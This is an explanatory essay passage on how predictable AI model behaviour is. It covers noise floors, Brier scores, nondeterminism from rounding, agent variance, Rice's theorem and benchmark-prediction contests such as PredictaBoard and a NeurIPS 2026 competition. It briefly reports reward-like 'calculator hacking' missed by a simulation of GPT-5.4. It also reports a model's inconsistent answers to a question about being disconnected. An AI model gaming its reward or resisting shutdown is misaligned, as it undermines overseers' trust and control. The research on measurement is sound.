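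Even when teams agree, they may all have missed the same pattern. Suppose a model misbehaves exactly when the number of letters in a prompt is divisible by seven. If no team thinks of counting letters, every team will reasonably predict a probability of 1/7 for every prompt. The teams will agree perfectly and all get a Brier score of about 0.12, although the irreducible error is zero. Teams can also share errors because they learned from the same data. All 160 teams in the challenge used the same 2,121 families, so any chance pattern in that sample could have biased all their predictions in the same direction.

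Low scores also make teams look more alike than they are. If two well-calibrated teams each reach an R² of 0.2 using unrelated signals, the average squared gap between their predictions is 40 per cent of the outcome's variance, while each team's average squared error is 80 per cent of it. Their predictions are therefore closer to each other than to the truth, even though the teams have found nothing in common.

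If combining several teams' predictions doesn't improve on the best score, that is better evidence of a limit. In the imaginary case above, averaging the two sets of predictions would raise R² from 0.2 to 0.3. Salganik and colleagues got no substantial improvement from combining submissions, so the real teams had probably found much the same signal. This is partly because the winning entry for grades already combined three kinds of machine-learning model, weighted by their performance (*Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff*, 2019). Averaging also removes only the errors that differ between teams, so in the letter-counting example the average of a thousand teams is still 1/7.

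Organisers can also check whether more training data would help. If a method's accuracy stops improving as the sample grows, a shortage of cases is probably not what limits it, but another method might still improve. For example, once a program has fitted the best straight line to a curved relationship, more data won't help it, while a more flexible program would keep improving. The levelling off of accuracy in the Dutch birth challenge therefore applies only to the models that its organisers retrained.

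Choosing the winner on the holdout data makes the winner look better than it is. If 160 equally skilled teams had independent luck, the luckiest would on average score about 2.7 standard errors above its true level. But when teams make nearly the same predictions, their luck is far from independent, which fits Salganik and colleagues' judgement that the effect was small. This bias can't explain why the best score was low, but it does weaken the claim that at least this much is predictable. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, notes that neuroscientists call this double use of data "double dipping" and that the standard remedy is to evaluate on data that played no part in the selection. An organiser can do this by keeping back a second set of cases and scoring only the winner on it.

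### Completeness

Sometimes researchers can estimate the irreducible error directly. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, do this for several economic experiments and use the result to define a model's completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) ÷ (baseline error − irreducible error)

A model that does no better than the baseline scores 0, and one that predicts as well as the information allows scores 1.

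In one of the experiments, 179 students valued the same 50 lotteries by giving the lowest sure payment they would prefer to each one. The baseline predicted each lottery's average payout and had a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, a well-known account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, had an error of 67.38. Some of that error was unavoidable because students valued the same lottery differently. To estimate how much, Fudenberg and colleagues made a lookup table that predicts, for each lottery, the average answer in the training data. The table doesn't rely on any theory of how people value lotteries, so with enough answers per lottery it comes close to the best possible rule. Its error was 65.58, which makes the theory's completeness (103.81 − 67.38) ÷ (103.81 − 65.58), or 95 per cent.

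Another experiment gave the opposite result. People tried to write down random sequences of eight coin flips, and the models predicted the eighth flip from the first seven. Always saying 50 per cent gives an error of 0.25. The better of two published theories scored 0.2492, while the lookup table, with one row for each of the 128 possible openings, scored 0.2441. The theory had therefore captured only about 14 per cent of what was predictable, whereas the number of heads so far would alone have captured 59 per cent. Without the table for comparison, the theory's small improvement over 0.25 would have suggested that the task was almost random.

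Unlike a contest's best score, the table's error is some evidence that no predictor could do much better with the same information. It still includes some learning error, because each row averages a limited number of answers. With a tenth of the coin-flip data, the table's error was 0.2592, worse than always saying 50 per cent. A researcher who stopped there might have concluded that the flips were unpredictable. The error fell to 0.2504 with a fifth of the data, 0.2458 with half and 0.2441 with all of it.

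Fudenberg and colleagues' own figures suggest that the curve had not levelled off, although they treat it as if it had and put the remaining sampling error below 0.0001. The squared error of an average is inversely proportional to the sample size, and a curve of that form fits the results closely if the irreducible error is about 0.2425. The theory's completeness would then be about 11 per cent instead of 14. Fudenberg and colleagues also checked the table against a set of decision trees, which scored 0.2442. The two methods agreed almost exactly, but if the estimate of 0.2425 is right, both could still improve. The same correction hardly changes the 95 per cent for lotteries.

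High completeness doesn't mean that an outcome is close to fully predictable. Fudenberg and colleagues used the students' answers to five of the lotteries to sort them into three types. The lookup table's error on the other lotteries was then 55.45, compared with 65.58 without the sorting. The test data differed slightly, but the comparison supports Yan and Rahal's point that a ceiling can move when researchers learn something new about each person.

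A theory's completeness score also depends on how much the theory was fitted to the experiment's own data. Einsiedler tested three theories on the lotteries with gains, using parameter values from earlier research instead of values fitted to these students. Prospect theory kept 66 per cent of the completeness it had when fitted, while disappointment aversion, a rival theory, kept 3 per cent. A predictor trained on one AI model's behaviour could lose accuracy in a similar way when applied to another model.

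The lookup table works only with many outcomes for each combination of known facts. The coin-flip experiment had over 160 sequences for each opening. In the Fragile Families data, however, each child has a unique set of survey answers, so nobody can calculate the completeness of the winning models. An organiser studying a language model can create repeated outcomes by running the same prompt many times.

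## How much of a model's behaviour is random?

Running the same prompt many times shows how much a model's behaviour varies. This variation sets the noise floor, the error that even a predictor who knows the exact probability of every outcome would make.

### Deriving and estimating the noise floor

Suppose a prompt makes a model misbehave with probability p, and a predictor states the probability q. If the model misbehaves, the squared error is (1 − q)², and if it doesn't, the squared error is q². The expected Brier score is therefore:

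p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

A predictor can reduce the last term to zero by predicting q = p, but cannot reduce p(1 − p). The noise floor for a set of prompts is the average of p(1 − p) over all of them. For a single prompt, p(1 − p) is zero if the model always or never misbehaves, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the model misbehaves half the time.

The organiser doesn't know p but can estimate it by running the prompt k times. If the model misbehaves in c of the runs, the obvious estimate of p(1 − p) is (c/k)(1 − c/k). On average this is too low. With p = 0.5 and two runs, for example, the runs agree half the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and disagree half the time, which gives 0.25. The average is 0.125, only half the true value. In general the estimate is too small by a factor of (k − 1)/k, so the organiser has to multiply it by k/(k − 1):

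noise floor ≈ average over prompts of [k ÷ (k − 1)] × (c/k)(1 − c/k)

With two runs per prompt, the corrected estimate is half the share of prompts on which the runs disagree. The uncorrected estimate is always zero when there is only one run per prompt, and no correction can fix that.

Adding prompts doesn't remove the need for the correction, because the bias has the same direction on every prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) used an equivalent correction when comparing two models on maths problems with five answers per problem. Without it, the estimate of how much the models' true success rates differed from problem to problem was off by about 70 per cent, even with 2,000 problems.

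### One answer or many

Suppose a contest has 100 prompts. The model misbehaves in 2 per cent of runs on 90 of them and in 50 per cent of runs on the other 10, so the average rate is 0.068. The organiser runs each prompt once and asks teams to predict the outcomes. A predictor who says 0.068 every time has an expected Brier score of 0.068 × 0.932 = 0.0634. A predictor who knows the true rate for each prompt has an expected score of (90 × 0.0196 + 10 × 0.25) ÷ 100 = 0.0426. Knowing the rates perfectly therefore explains only 33 per cent of the variance in single outcomes.

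If the best team in this contest reached an R² of 0.3, it would have explained nearly all the variation that could be predicted, though a reader who remembered the Fragile Families results might conclude that the model was very hard to predict. A provider could also use the team's findings to prevent almost three-quarters of the misbehaviour by refusing a tenth of the prompts, because the 10 risky prompts account for 5 of the 6.8 expected cases.

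The ceiling is only 33 per cent because the organiser scored single runs. If the teams instead predict the share of k runs in which the model misbehaves, much of the chance averages out. The true rates have a variance of 0.0634 − 0.0426, or about 0.0207 when calculated from unrounded figures, and chance adds 0.0426/k. With the same model, prompts and teams, a perfect predictor would then explain 83 per cent of the variance with 10 runs per prompt and 98 per cent with 100.

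*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the single-run ceiling for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools such as web search. The paper calls it the "intraclass correlation", the share of the variance in single outcomes that comes from differences between questions. The agents attempted each question in a test set called GAIA 64 times. On the 26 hardest questions, the intraclass correlation was 0.30 for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.63 for one built on the newer GPT-5. Even someone who knew the GPT-4o agent's exact success rate on each of these questions could therefore explain only 30 per cent of the variance in its single results.

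Chance accounts for a smaller share of the variation in GPT-5's results than in GPT-4o's, and in that sense Mustahsan and colleagues are right to conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable. But the amount of random variation is larger for GPT-5. Their figures imply a noise floor of about 0.09 for GPT-5 and 0.04 for GPT-4o, whose results varied little because it answered only 6.6 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 44.2 per cent for GPT-5. Chance's share is still smaller for GPT-5 because the differences between questions, which a predictor can learn, grew even more than the random variation.

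### Sampling and rounding

The most obvious source of randomness is token sampling. The temperature setting controls how strongly the software favours likelier tokens, and at a temperature of 0 it always takes the likeliest one. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, chance caused more of the variation in results than differences between questions did at a temperature of 0.8, but less at 0.2. The noise floor therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model.

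In practice, a noise floor often remains even at a temperature of 0, where every p should be 0 or 1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

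The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again, but 4 + 4 + 1000 gives 1010. When two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding error can change which one scores higher, which can then change the rest of the answer.

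According to Thinking Machines, the order changes because a server processes several users' requests together and splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The company disputes the common explanation that a graphics chip does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable sequence. Its engineers rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 answers came out identical, which is strong evidence for their account. With the fix, a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

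Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how rounding affects test scores. They ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and number of simultaneous requests. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With a more precise 32-bit format, the accuracy did not vary, but that format doubles the memory and time needed. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) presents a less resource-intensive correction that makes outputs from different number formats more similar, but not necessarily identical.

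The 9 points amount to only about three problems, since each of the 30 is worth more than 3 points. On a larger set of 500 maths problems, more than 90 per cent of the same model's answers diverged at some token, but its score had a standard deviation of only 1 point.

### Agents and their surroundings

Small differences can grow more when a model works as an agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, testing 12 combinations of model, supporting software and temperature ten times each. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 made runs diverge later but didn't make the scores steadier.

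For example, in one pair of runs at temperature 0, the agent had to change how a program splits lists into pages. Its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

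Most of this chance doesn't show in an agent's total score. Over ten runs with one set of supporting software, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4 per cent of 500 problems, and its total ranged from 31.6 to 37.0 per cent. But in five attempts it would solve only 15.5 per cent of the problems every time, and a further 37 per cent some of the time. The variance of the total between runs equals the noise floor divided by the number of problems, so the standard deviation of 1.5 points implies a noise floor of about 0.015² × 500 = 0.11. The variance of single outcomes is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23, so a perfect predictor could explain only about half of it. This figure is rough because ten runs are too few to measure the spread precisely. Wang shows that results for each question give a far more precise estimate.

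Agents also depend on things outside the model. A website may change between two runs, or a search service may be slow. Mustahsan and colleagues counted any run that took more than 120 seconds as a failure, so a slow connection could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Such events happen after the predictor has seen all the information. None of these experiments varied the outside conditions while keeping the model's own choices fixed, so we don't know how much of the agents' inconsistency comes from those conditions.

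Some failures are very consistent. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate ordinary business software. On one expenses task, two models both had a best score of 0.80 in three runs, but one of them reached it only once. A third model was the worst at the task but the easiest to predict, because it scored 0.10 every time.

### Do mistakes become more random with longer reasoning?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in a consistent way, as they would if they were pursuing a wrong goal, or in a haphazard way. They collected about 30 answers to each question from Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. For each one they split the model's error into two parts:

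error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and the variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. The researchers call the variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". If a model always gives the same wrong answer, its error-incoherence is 0. If its code passes a test in 90 per cent of runs, the error of 0.1 is the sum of a squared bias of 0.01 (0.1²) and a variance of 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 90 per cent.

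Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in programming tasks, with the number of actions. Models reason longer about hard questions, so to control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of them, so length itself may not be the cause. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was very noisy.

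They therefore expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they add that consistent errors could still dominate if developers train a model towards the wrong objective.

On any single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so high error-incoherence doesn't mean that a model is hard to predict. A test that the model's code passes 90 per cent of the time has an error-incoherence of 90 per cent, and one that it passes 10 per cent of the time has an error-incoherence of 10 per cent, but both add 0.09 to the noise floor. A model's error-incoherence can therefore rise because it sometimes succeeds at something it used to fail every time.

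In the science and general-knowledge tests, the researchers changed the example questions in the prompt between runs, so some of the variance comes from differences in the input, which a predictor could see. In the programming and safety tests, they repeated the same prompt. On one safety question, about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every run. The researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest, but it shows that predicting a single answer to some safety questions can be little better than a coin toss.

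### Sibling models

If a model hasn't been trained yet, its behaviour will also depend on the training seed, which determines random choices such as the starting values of the parameters. Changing only the seed gives a sibling model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models with hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the siblings fell into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low.

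Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so for a more realistic test the team took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and randomised only its last attention layer and its output layer. They then trained it further on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 10 per cent of the data, some of the resulting models scored close to zero on a multiple-choice test because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format. The others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. At 5 per cent most models failed to learn the format, and above 20 per cent all of them learned it. A version three times as large had no cluster of near-zero scores at 10 per cent.

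The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail score with a continuous measure of error, so a strict pass mark did not cause them. However, the language-model experiment is mostly about learning an answer format, and randomising two layers disturbs a model much less than training it from scratch. The experiment shows that a seed can determine whether a model has an ability, but it doesn't show how often this happens in the largest models.

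If half of all sibling models, trained from the same plan with different seeds, acquire an ability, a predictor who knows only the plan faces a noise floor of 0.25, the highest possible. Once a model has been trained, a short test shows whether it has the ability. The training seed therefore adds to the noise floor in contests on future capabilities, but not in contests on an existing model's triggers.

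Chance also makes it hard to predict how two versions of a model will differ. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions trained from the same starting point. The standard error from real differences between the problems was only about a sixth of the standard error from chance. The variances are therefore in a ratio of about 1 to 36, so even perfect knowledge of both versions would explain only about 3 per cent of the variance in the difference between single attempts. With 36 attempts per problem, such knowledge would explain about half. An organiser who wanted teams to predict, prompt by prompt, how a new version differs from the old one would need many runs of each.

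### Predicting a model with a copy of itself

A predictor with a copy of the subject model can run it on each hidden prompt and submit the share of runs in which it misbehaved. If p is the model's probability of misbehaving on a prompt, the expected Brier score with m runs per prompt is p(1 − p)(1 + 1/m), averaged over the prompts. The 1/m term comes from random variation in the copy's runs.

In the 100-prompt example, one run per prompt gives a score of 0.0853, which is worse than the 0.0634 from always predicting the average rate. Two runs give 0.0640, still slightly worse. Three give 0.0569, and 100 give 0.0431, just above the noise floor of 0.0426. A predictor with enough computing power can therefore remove almost all the learning error without understanding why the model misbehaves.

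A predictor with a copy of the model could in principle score below the noise floor, because the software's "random" draws come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that always produces the same sequence of numbers from the same starting number. A predictor who also knew that starting number, and could exactly reproduce the rounding in the model's calculations, would know every token in advance and have a Brier score of zero.

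By Yan and Rahal's strict standard, a chatbot's answer contains no irreducible randomness. Hendry and Mizon's definition works better here because it makes randomness depend on the information available. The answer is random if you know only the prompt and the parameters, but fully determined if you also know the starting number and the state of the server. Nobody knows those last two before a conversation happens, so the noise floor is still the practical limit for predictions made before release.

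Running a copy of a model is a poor way to predict rare behaviour. If 1,000 runs of a prompt produce no misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The predictor also has to reproduce the model's surroundings, as OpenAI found when its simulation of GPT-5.4 missed most of the "calculator hacking" in the real product. And a predictor can only run prompts that somebody has thought of.

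### Limits from computability theory

A developer would much prefer a program that could inspect a model and report whether any input will ever make it misbehave. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules out such a program if it has to work on all possible software. The theorem states that if a question about what programs do has different answers for different programs, no program can answer it correctly for all of them.

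The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program P, whether P ever finishes. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program will ever print a forbidden sentence. We could then switch off the printing in any program P and add an instruction to print the forbidden sentence when P finishes. Running the checker on this new program would show whether P ever finishes. This would work for every P, which contradicts Turing's result, so the checker can't exist.

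A language model is much more limited than "any program". It has fixed parameters, a maximum prompt length and a fixed amount of arithmetic per token. The number of possible prompts is finite, so someone could in principle test them all. In practice there are far too many, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 to the power of 5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. Rice's theorem becomes relevant when a model acts as an agent that can write and run programs without limits on time or memory. If someone tells such an agent to run a program and delete a file when the program finishes, no general method can determine whether the agent will ever delete the file.

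Predictions can also fail because the agent reads them. If an agent is instructed to do the opposite of what is predicted, every yes-or-no prediction it sees will be wrong. An organiser can avoid this by keeping the predictions secret.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process "computationally irreducible" if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by carrying out every step. Generating the exact text of a long answer may well be such a process, but predictors seldom need the exact text, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

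Rice's theorem doesn't determine how often prediction fails in ordinary cases either. Programmers regularly prove that particular programs will finish, although no method works for all programs. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) similarly points out that proofs that language models must sometimes state falsehoods don't show how many failures to expect on a given task. Only testing on holdout data can show how well a predictor that uses little compute works for a particular model and the kinds of prompt that people actually send.

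## What have open challenges on AI answers measured so far?

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) was an early public test of this kind, with people as the predictors. In this online game, players read a question, such as what the capital of France is, and enter a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that GPT-4, an OpenAI model then among the most capable, answers it correctly. Carlini had noticed that many people speak very confidently about what language models can and can't do, and suspected that most of them didn't know what current models were capable of. Asking for a probability exposes this overconfidence, because when GPT-4 answers incorrectly, a player who said 1 receives a much larger penalty than a player who said 0.7.

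*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players only marginally beat random guessing. This is weak evidence about how accurate predictions could get, because the players had no training set of GPT-4's answers to study and had to rely mostly on what they already believed about it.

Those beliefs may have been misleading. Vafa and colleagues (2024) studied what people conclude about a model from answers they have already seen. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues' summary, people overestimated how well the models would do next, especially with larger models and high stakes. Vafa and colleagues argue that the best model is the one whose successes people can predict most reliably. Zhou and colleagues (2024), also cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues, found that a model's success on difficult questions does not guarantee success on easy ones in the same subject.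 It's natural to expect otherwise, because a person who can solve a hard calculus problem can almost always solve an easy one.

### Programs as predictors

Pacchiardi and colleagues had programs make the predictions instead of players. They collected the recorded answers of 41 language models to 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. For 38 of the models, they also had answers to 5,761 problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Each predictor uses one model's results on the training questions to estimate the probability that the same model will answer each hidden question correctly.

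The rules let a predictor use the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes the question, but not the model's answer. A provider could therefore decline a question before spending compute on a bad answer.

The team's own predictors used only the text of the question. Each combined one of four ways of turning text into numbers with one of three learning algorithms (two versions of logistic regression and an ensemble of decision trees). With 41 models, this gives 41 × 4 × 3 = 492 pairs of a model and a predictor. Most pairs did about as well as chance, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. On a scale similar to R², the best pairs scored about 0.15.

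To find out whether such predictions are useful, Pacchiardi and colleagues calculated how many questions a provider could accept while keeping the model's error rate below a chosen limit. Suppose a model answers 7 of 10 questions correctly, and a predictor ranks the questions from most to least likely to be answered correctly. The model gets the questions ranked fifth, eighth and tenth wrong. Its accuracy is 100 per cent if the provider accepts only the top four questions, 86 per cent with the top seven and 70 per cent with all ten. A provider that tolerates 20 per cent errors could therefore accept seven questions, and one that tolerates 10 per cent could accept four. An accuracy-rejection curve plots the model's accuracy on the accepted questions against the share of questions rejected.

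The table gives the largest share of questions that any pair could accept at each of three error limits. For comparison, it includes the share for a perfect predictor of a model that answers 75 per cent of the questions correctly, as the best model did on MMLU-Pro. At the 20 per cent limit, the perfect predictor accepts all the correct answers and enough wrong ones to make up a fifth of the accepted answers, so its share is 0.75 ÷ 0.8 = 0.94.

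| Tolerated errors | Best pair, MMLU-Pro | Perfect predictor, 75% accuracy | Best pair, BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.848 | 0.94 | 0.495 |
| 10% | 0.222 | 0.83 | 0.040 |
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.79 | 0.000 |

The 20 per cent limit is easy to meet for a model that is wrong only 25 per cent of the time, because the predictor has to remove just a few of the likeliest failures. At 5 per cent, the predictor has to find questions on which the model almost never fails, and even the best pair managed this for only a twentieth of the questions. These figures slightly overstate performance, because each is the best of hundreds of pairs on the test data. The pair that did best at the 10 per cent limit could not accept any questions at 5 per cent.

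The last column shows results for predictors trained on MMLU-Pro and tested on BIG-Bench Hard. Pacchiardi and colleagues take the lower figures as evidence that performance on an unfamiliar benchmark is hard to predict. That is probably part of the explanation, but the two columns also involve different models. Versions of GPT-4o produced all the best results on MMLU-Pro, and the dataset has no GPT-4o answers to BIG-Bench Hard. Some of the drop may therefore come from less accurate models, which leave fewer questions that a provider can safely accept.

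Pacchiardi and colleagues built PredictaBoard so that other researchers could add predictors, but the published scores come from one group using simple methods. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) presents one possible improvement. It shows that a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's activations, could estimate the model's chance of success after it had read a maths or programming question but before it had written anything. The questions that the activations marked as difficult differed systematically from those that people found difficult, which may be another reason why Carlini's players did so badly.

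### The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition

A newer contest, run by the AIMS lab at Stanford University, is much closer to the Fragile Families design, with many teams predicting the same hidden outcomes. NeurIPS (2026), a major machine-learning conference, chose it as one of 16 competitions for its 2026 meeting. AIMS gives the rules in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*.

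The contest is about whether AI systems answer test questions correctly. A "subject" is a combination of a model, its harness (the software that runs it and gives it tools), the harness version, and the setting for how much the model reasons. The same model in two harnesses counts as two subjects. An "item" is a question or task, including any tools that come with it. A "response" is the outcome of one attempt, scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

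If a subject attempted an item three times, a team can give only one probability for all three responses but is scored on each of them, so the scores include the noise floor.

For each prediction, a team's program receives the subject's name, developer, release date and settings, and the item's text. The program can't run the subject on the item, but the rules allow it to use other language models, so a team could have a different model attempt the item to see how hard it is. This might help, because Pacchiardi and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues showed in 2022 that smaller models can predict the performance of larger ones on certain tasks.

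AIMS randomly assigned whole benchmarks to either a public training pool or a private test pool, so every hidden question comes from a benchmark for which the organisers have given the teams no results. This is harder than PredictaBoard's main test, in which the training and hidden questions came from the same benchmark. A team that has learned which chemistry questions a model gets wrong may have to predict whether that model can book flights or repair software.

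Programs can see some responses from the new benchmarks. For each pairing of a subject with a benchmark, AIMS randomly splits the items into a learning half and a scoring half. It scores the program's predictions for the same items in the scoring half six times, after revealing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 responses from the learning half. AIMS calls these numbers label budgets, where a label is a revealed response. Responses in the scoring half stay hidden.

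A program can choose which responses to see. Candidates arrive one at a time in random order, and the program either uses up a label on the current one or skips it permanently. Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *SKILLEVAL* that 20 well-chosen answers were about as useful as 100 random ones for estimating a new model's benchmark scores. But their program could pick from all the questions, so the gain may be smaller when candidates arrive one at a time.

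The budget applies to each pairing separately, and a program can also see the responses revealed for other pairings in the same evaluation. If ten subjects have taken one benchmark, a budget of one gives the program up to ten responses to that benchmark. The program may be able to tell from these that the benchmark is very hard, even if it has seen only one response from the subject in question.

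Teams submit code, and AIMS runs it on the private data, so the hidden questions never leave the platform. Each run can take up to eight hours. The code can contact approved AI services but cannot search the web, where it might find published results for the hidden benchmarks. During development, AIMS scores each submission on a fresh sample of at most 1,000 subject-item pairs from the test data. For the final assessment, AIMS uses the same sample for all teams, reruns the released code and grades a technical report from each team.

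### One score for six label budgets

AIMS combines the Brier scores at the six budgets into one number. If Bₙ is the Brier score after n labels, then:

score = 0.1 B₀ + 0.2 B₁ + 0.2 B₃ + 0.2 B₇ + 0.2 B₁₅ + 0.1 B₃₁

The weights come from plotting the Brier score against log₂(n + 1), which spaces the budgets equally at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. AIMS joins the six points with straight lines and takes the average height of the resulting line. The average height of each segment is the mean of its two ends, so the inner points count twice as much as the end points because they belong to two segments instead of one.

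In the organisers' illustration, a program has Brier scores of 0.22, 0.18, 0.145, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09 at the six budgets. The first and last scores are weighted 0.1 each and the middle four 0.2 each, which gives a total of 0.140. Half of the weight is on the budgets of 0, 1 and 3, so a team can't win only by predicting well after its program has seen many responses. AIMS calculates this total for every pairing of a subject and a benchmark, then averages the pairings equally.

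A program can get a good combined score without distinguishing between questions. For example, it could ignore the text and, after seeing c correct answers among n labels, predict (c + 1) ÷ (n + 2) for every item. Its prediction would start at 0.5 and gradually approach the subject's average. If the subject answers 90 per cent of a benchmark correctly, the program's expected Brier scores are 0.25, 0.171, 0.126, 0.106, 0.097 and 0.093 as the number of labels grows. Its combined score is 0.134, slightly better than the 0.140 in the organisers' illustration.

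If the subject answers 70 per cent correctly, the same program scores 0.235. The program has equally little predictive skill in both cases, and the scores differ because a subject that nearly always succeeds is easier to predict. A winning score of 0.14 would therefore mean little without the score of a simple counting program on the same pairings. AIMS provides reference programs that teams can build on, and publishing those programs' scores on the final sample would allow this comparison.

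No results were public by early December 2026. AIMS announced an earlier round in April in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026), with a deadline in August and winners due in September. On *AI Measurement Science*, the page for a workshop on 9 October, AIMS invited teams to write up their methods, but the programme lists no winners or scores. The deadline for code in the NeurIPS round was 20 November, according to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*. NeurIPS lets organisers publish an analysis afterwards, so results may follow.

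### Ability and difficulty

Until then, the best guide to what the teams might achieve is other research on the same problem. Much of it uses item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, describe its purpose as analysing and predicting how individuals answer a set of test questions. The simplest version gives each test-taker i an ability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty bⱼ. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) applies it to language models with this formula:

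probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − bⱼ))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of success is 50 per cent. The chance is 73 per cent if its ability is one unit higher and 27 per cent if it is one unit lower. A computer estimates abilities and difficulties from a large table of right and wrong answers by finding the values that make those answers most likely. For example, a question that only the strongest models get right will have a high estimated difficulty.

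Unlike a plain average, this accounts for the difficulty of the test. If two models both score 60 per cent but one took a much harder test, that model probably has more ability. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026), a textbook from the lab behind the competition, treats all AI testing in the same way, as estimating hidden properties from observed answers.

The simplest version assumes that a model with more ability has a better chance on every question, so it can't represent a model that is better than another at geometry but worse at law. Multidimensional versions can, because they give each model several abilities and each question its own mix of demands. Another common extension gives every question a "discrimination", which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

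### Questions that no model has answered

Item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from the answers that other models gave, so it can't be used on its own for new questions. In the competition, a program with no labels has no answers to the hidden questions. Researchers get round this by predicting the difficulty from the question's text. They use a language model to turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then train a program to estimate the question's properties from those numbers.

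Arda and colleagues measured how much less accurate predictions are for new questions, using 36 million responses from 3,811 models to 9,523 questions. A standard item response model with difficulty and discrimination had an AUROC of 0.86 when other models' answers to the same questions were available, but it could not make predictions for new questions. Two methods that use the question text could, with AUROCs of about 0.75 for IRTNet, an existing neural network, and 0.72 for the team's own SkillEval. If their predictions were reduced to "right" or "wrong", these two methods would be correct on 68 to 69 per cent of the new questions, compared with 79 per cent for the standard model on familiar ones.

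SkillEval is less accurate than IRTNet but easier to understand. A language model lists the skills each question requires, SkillEval groups them into 100 skills, and each model being evaluated gets an ability score for each one. When Arda and colleagues retrained SkillEval from different random starting points, its scores for each skill had an average correlation of 0.96. The correlation for IRTNet's unnamed abilities was about zero, and at most 0.43 after the researchers corrected for differences in how each run arranged them. IRTNet can therefore predict an answer fairly well without giving a stable account of what the model is good at. Garip made a similar distinction between predicting and understanding human lives.

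An AUROC of 0.75 may also overstate how well a method predicts which questions a particular model will fail. The 3,811 models differ greatly in ability, so if the calculation pools all their answers, a method can score quite well just by giving strong models a higher probability of answering correctly than weak ones.

In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) measured the two kinds of prediction separately. They used one AUROC for how well a method ranks different models on the same question, and another for how well it ranks different questions for the same model. Their data covered 11 sets of questions, called scenarios, on subjects ranging from mathematics to facts from Wikipedia. Their multidimensional method did well on both measures when the training and test questions came from the same scenario.

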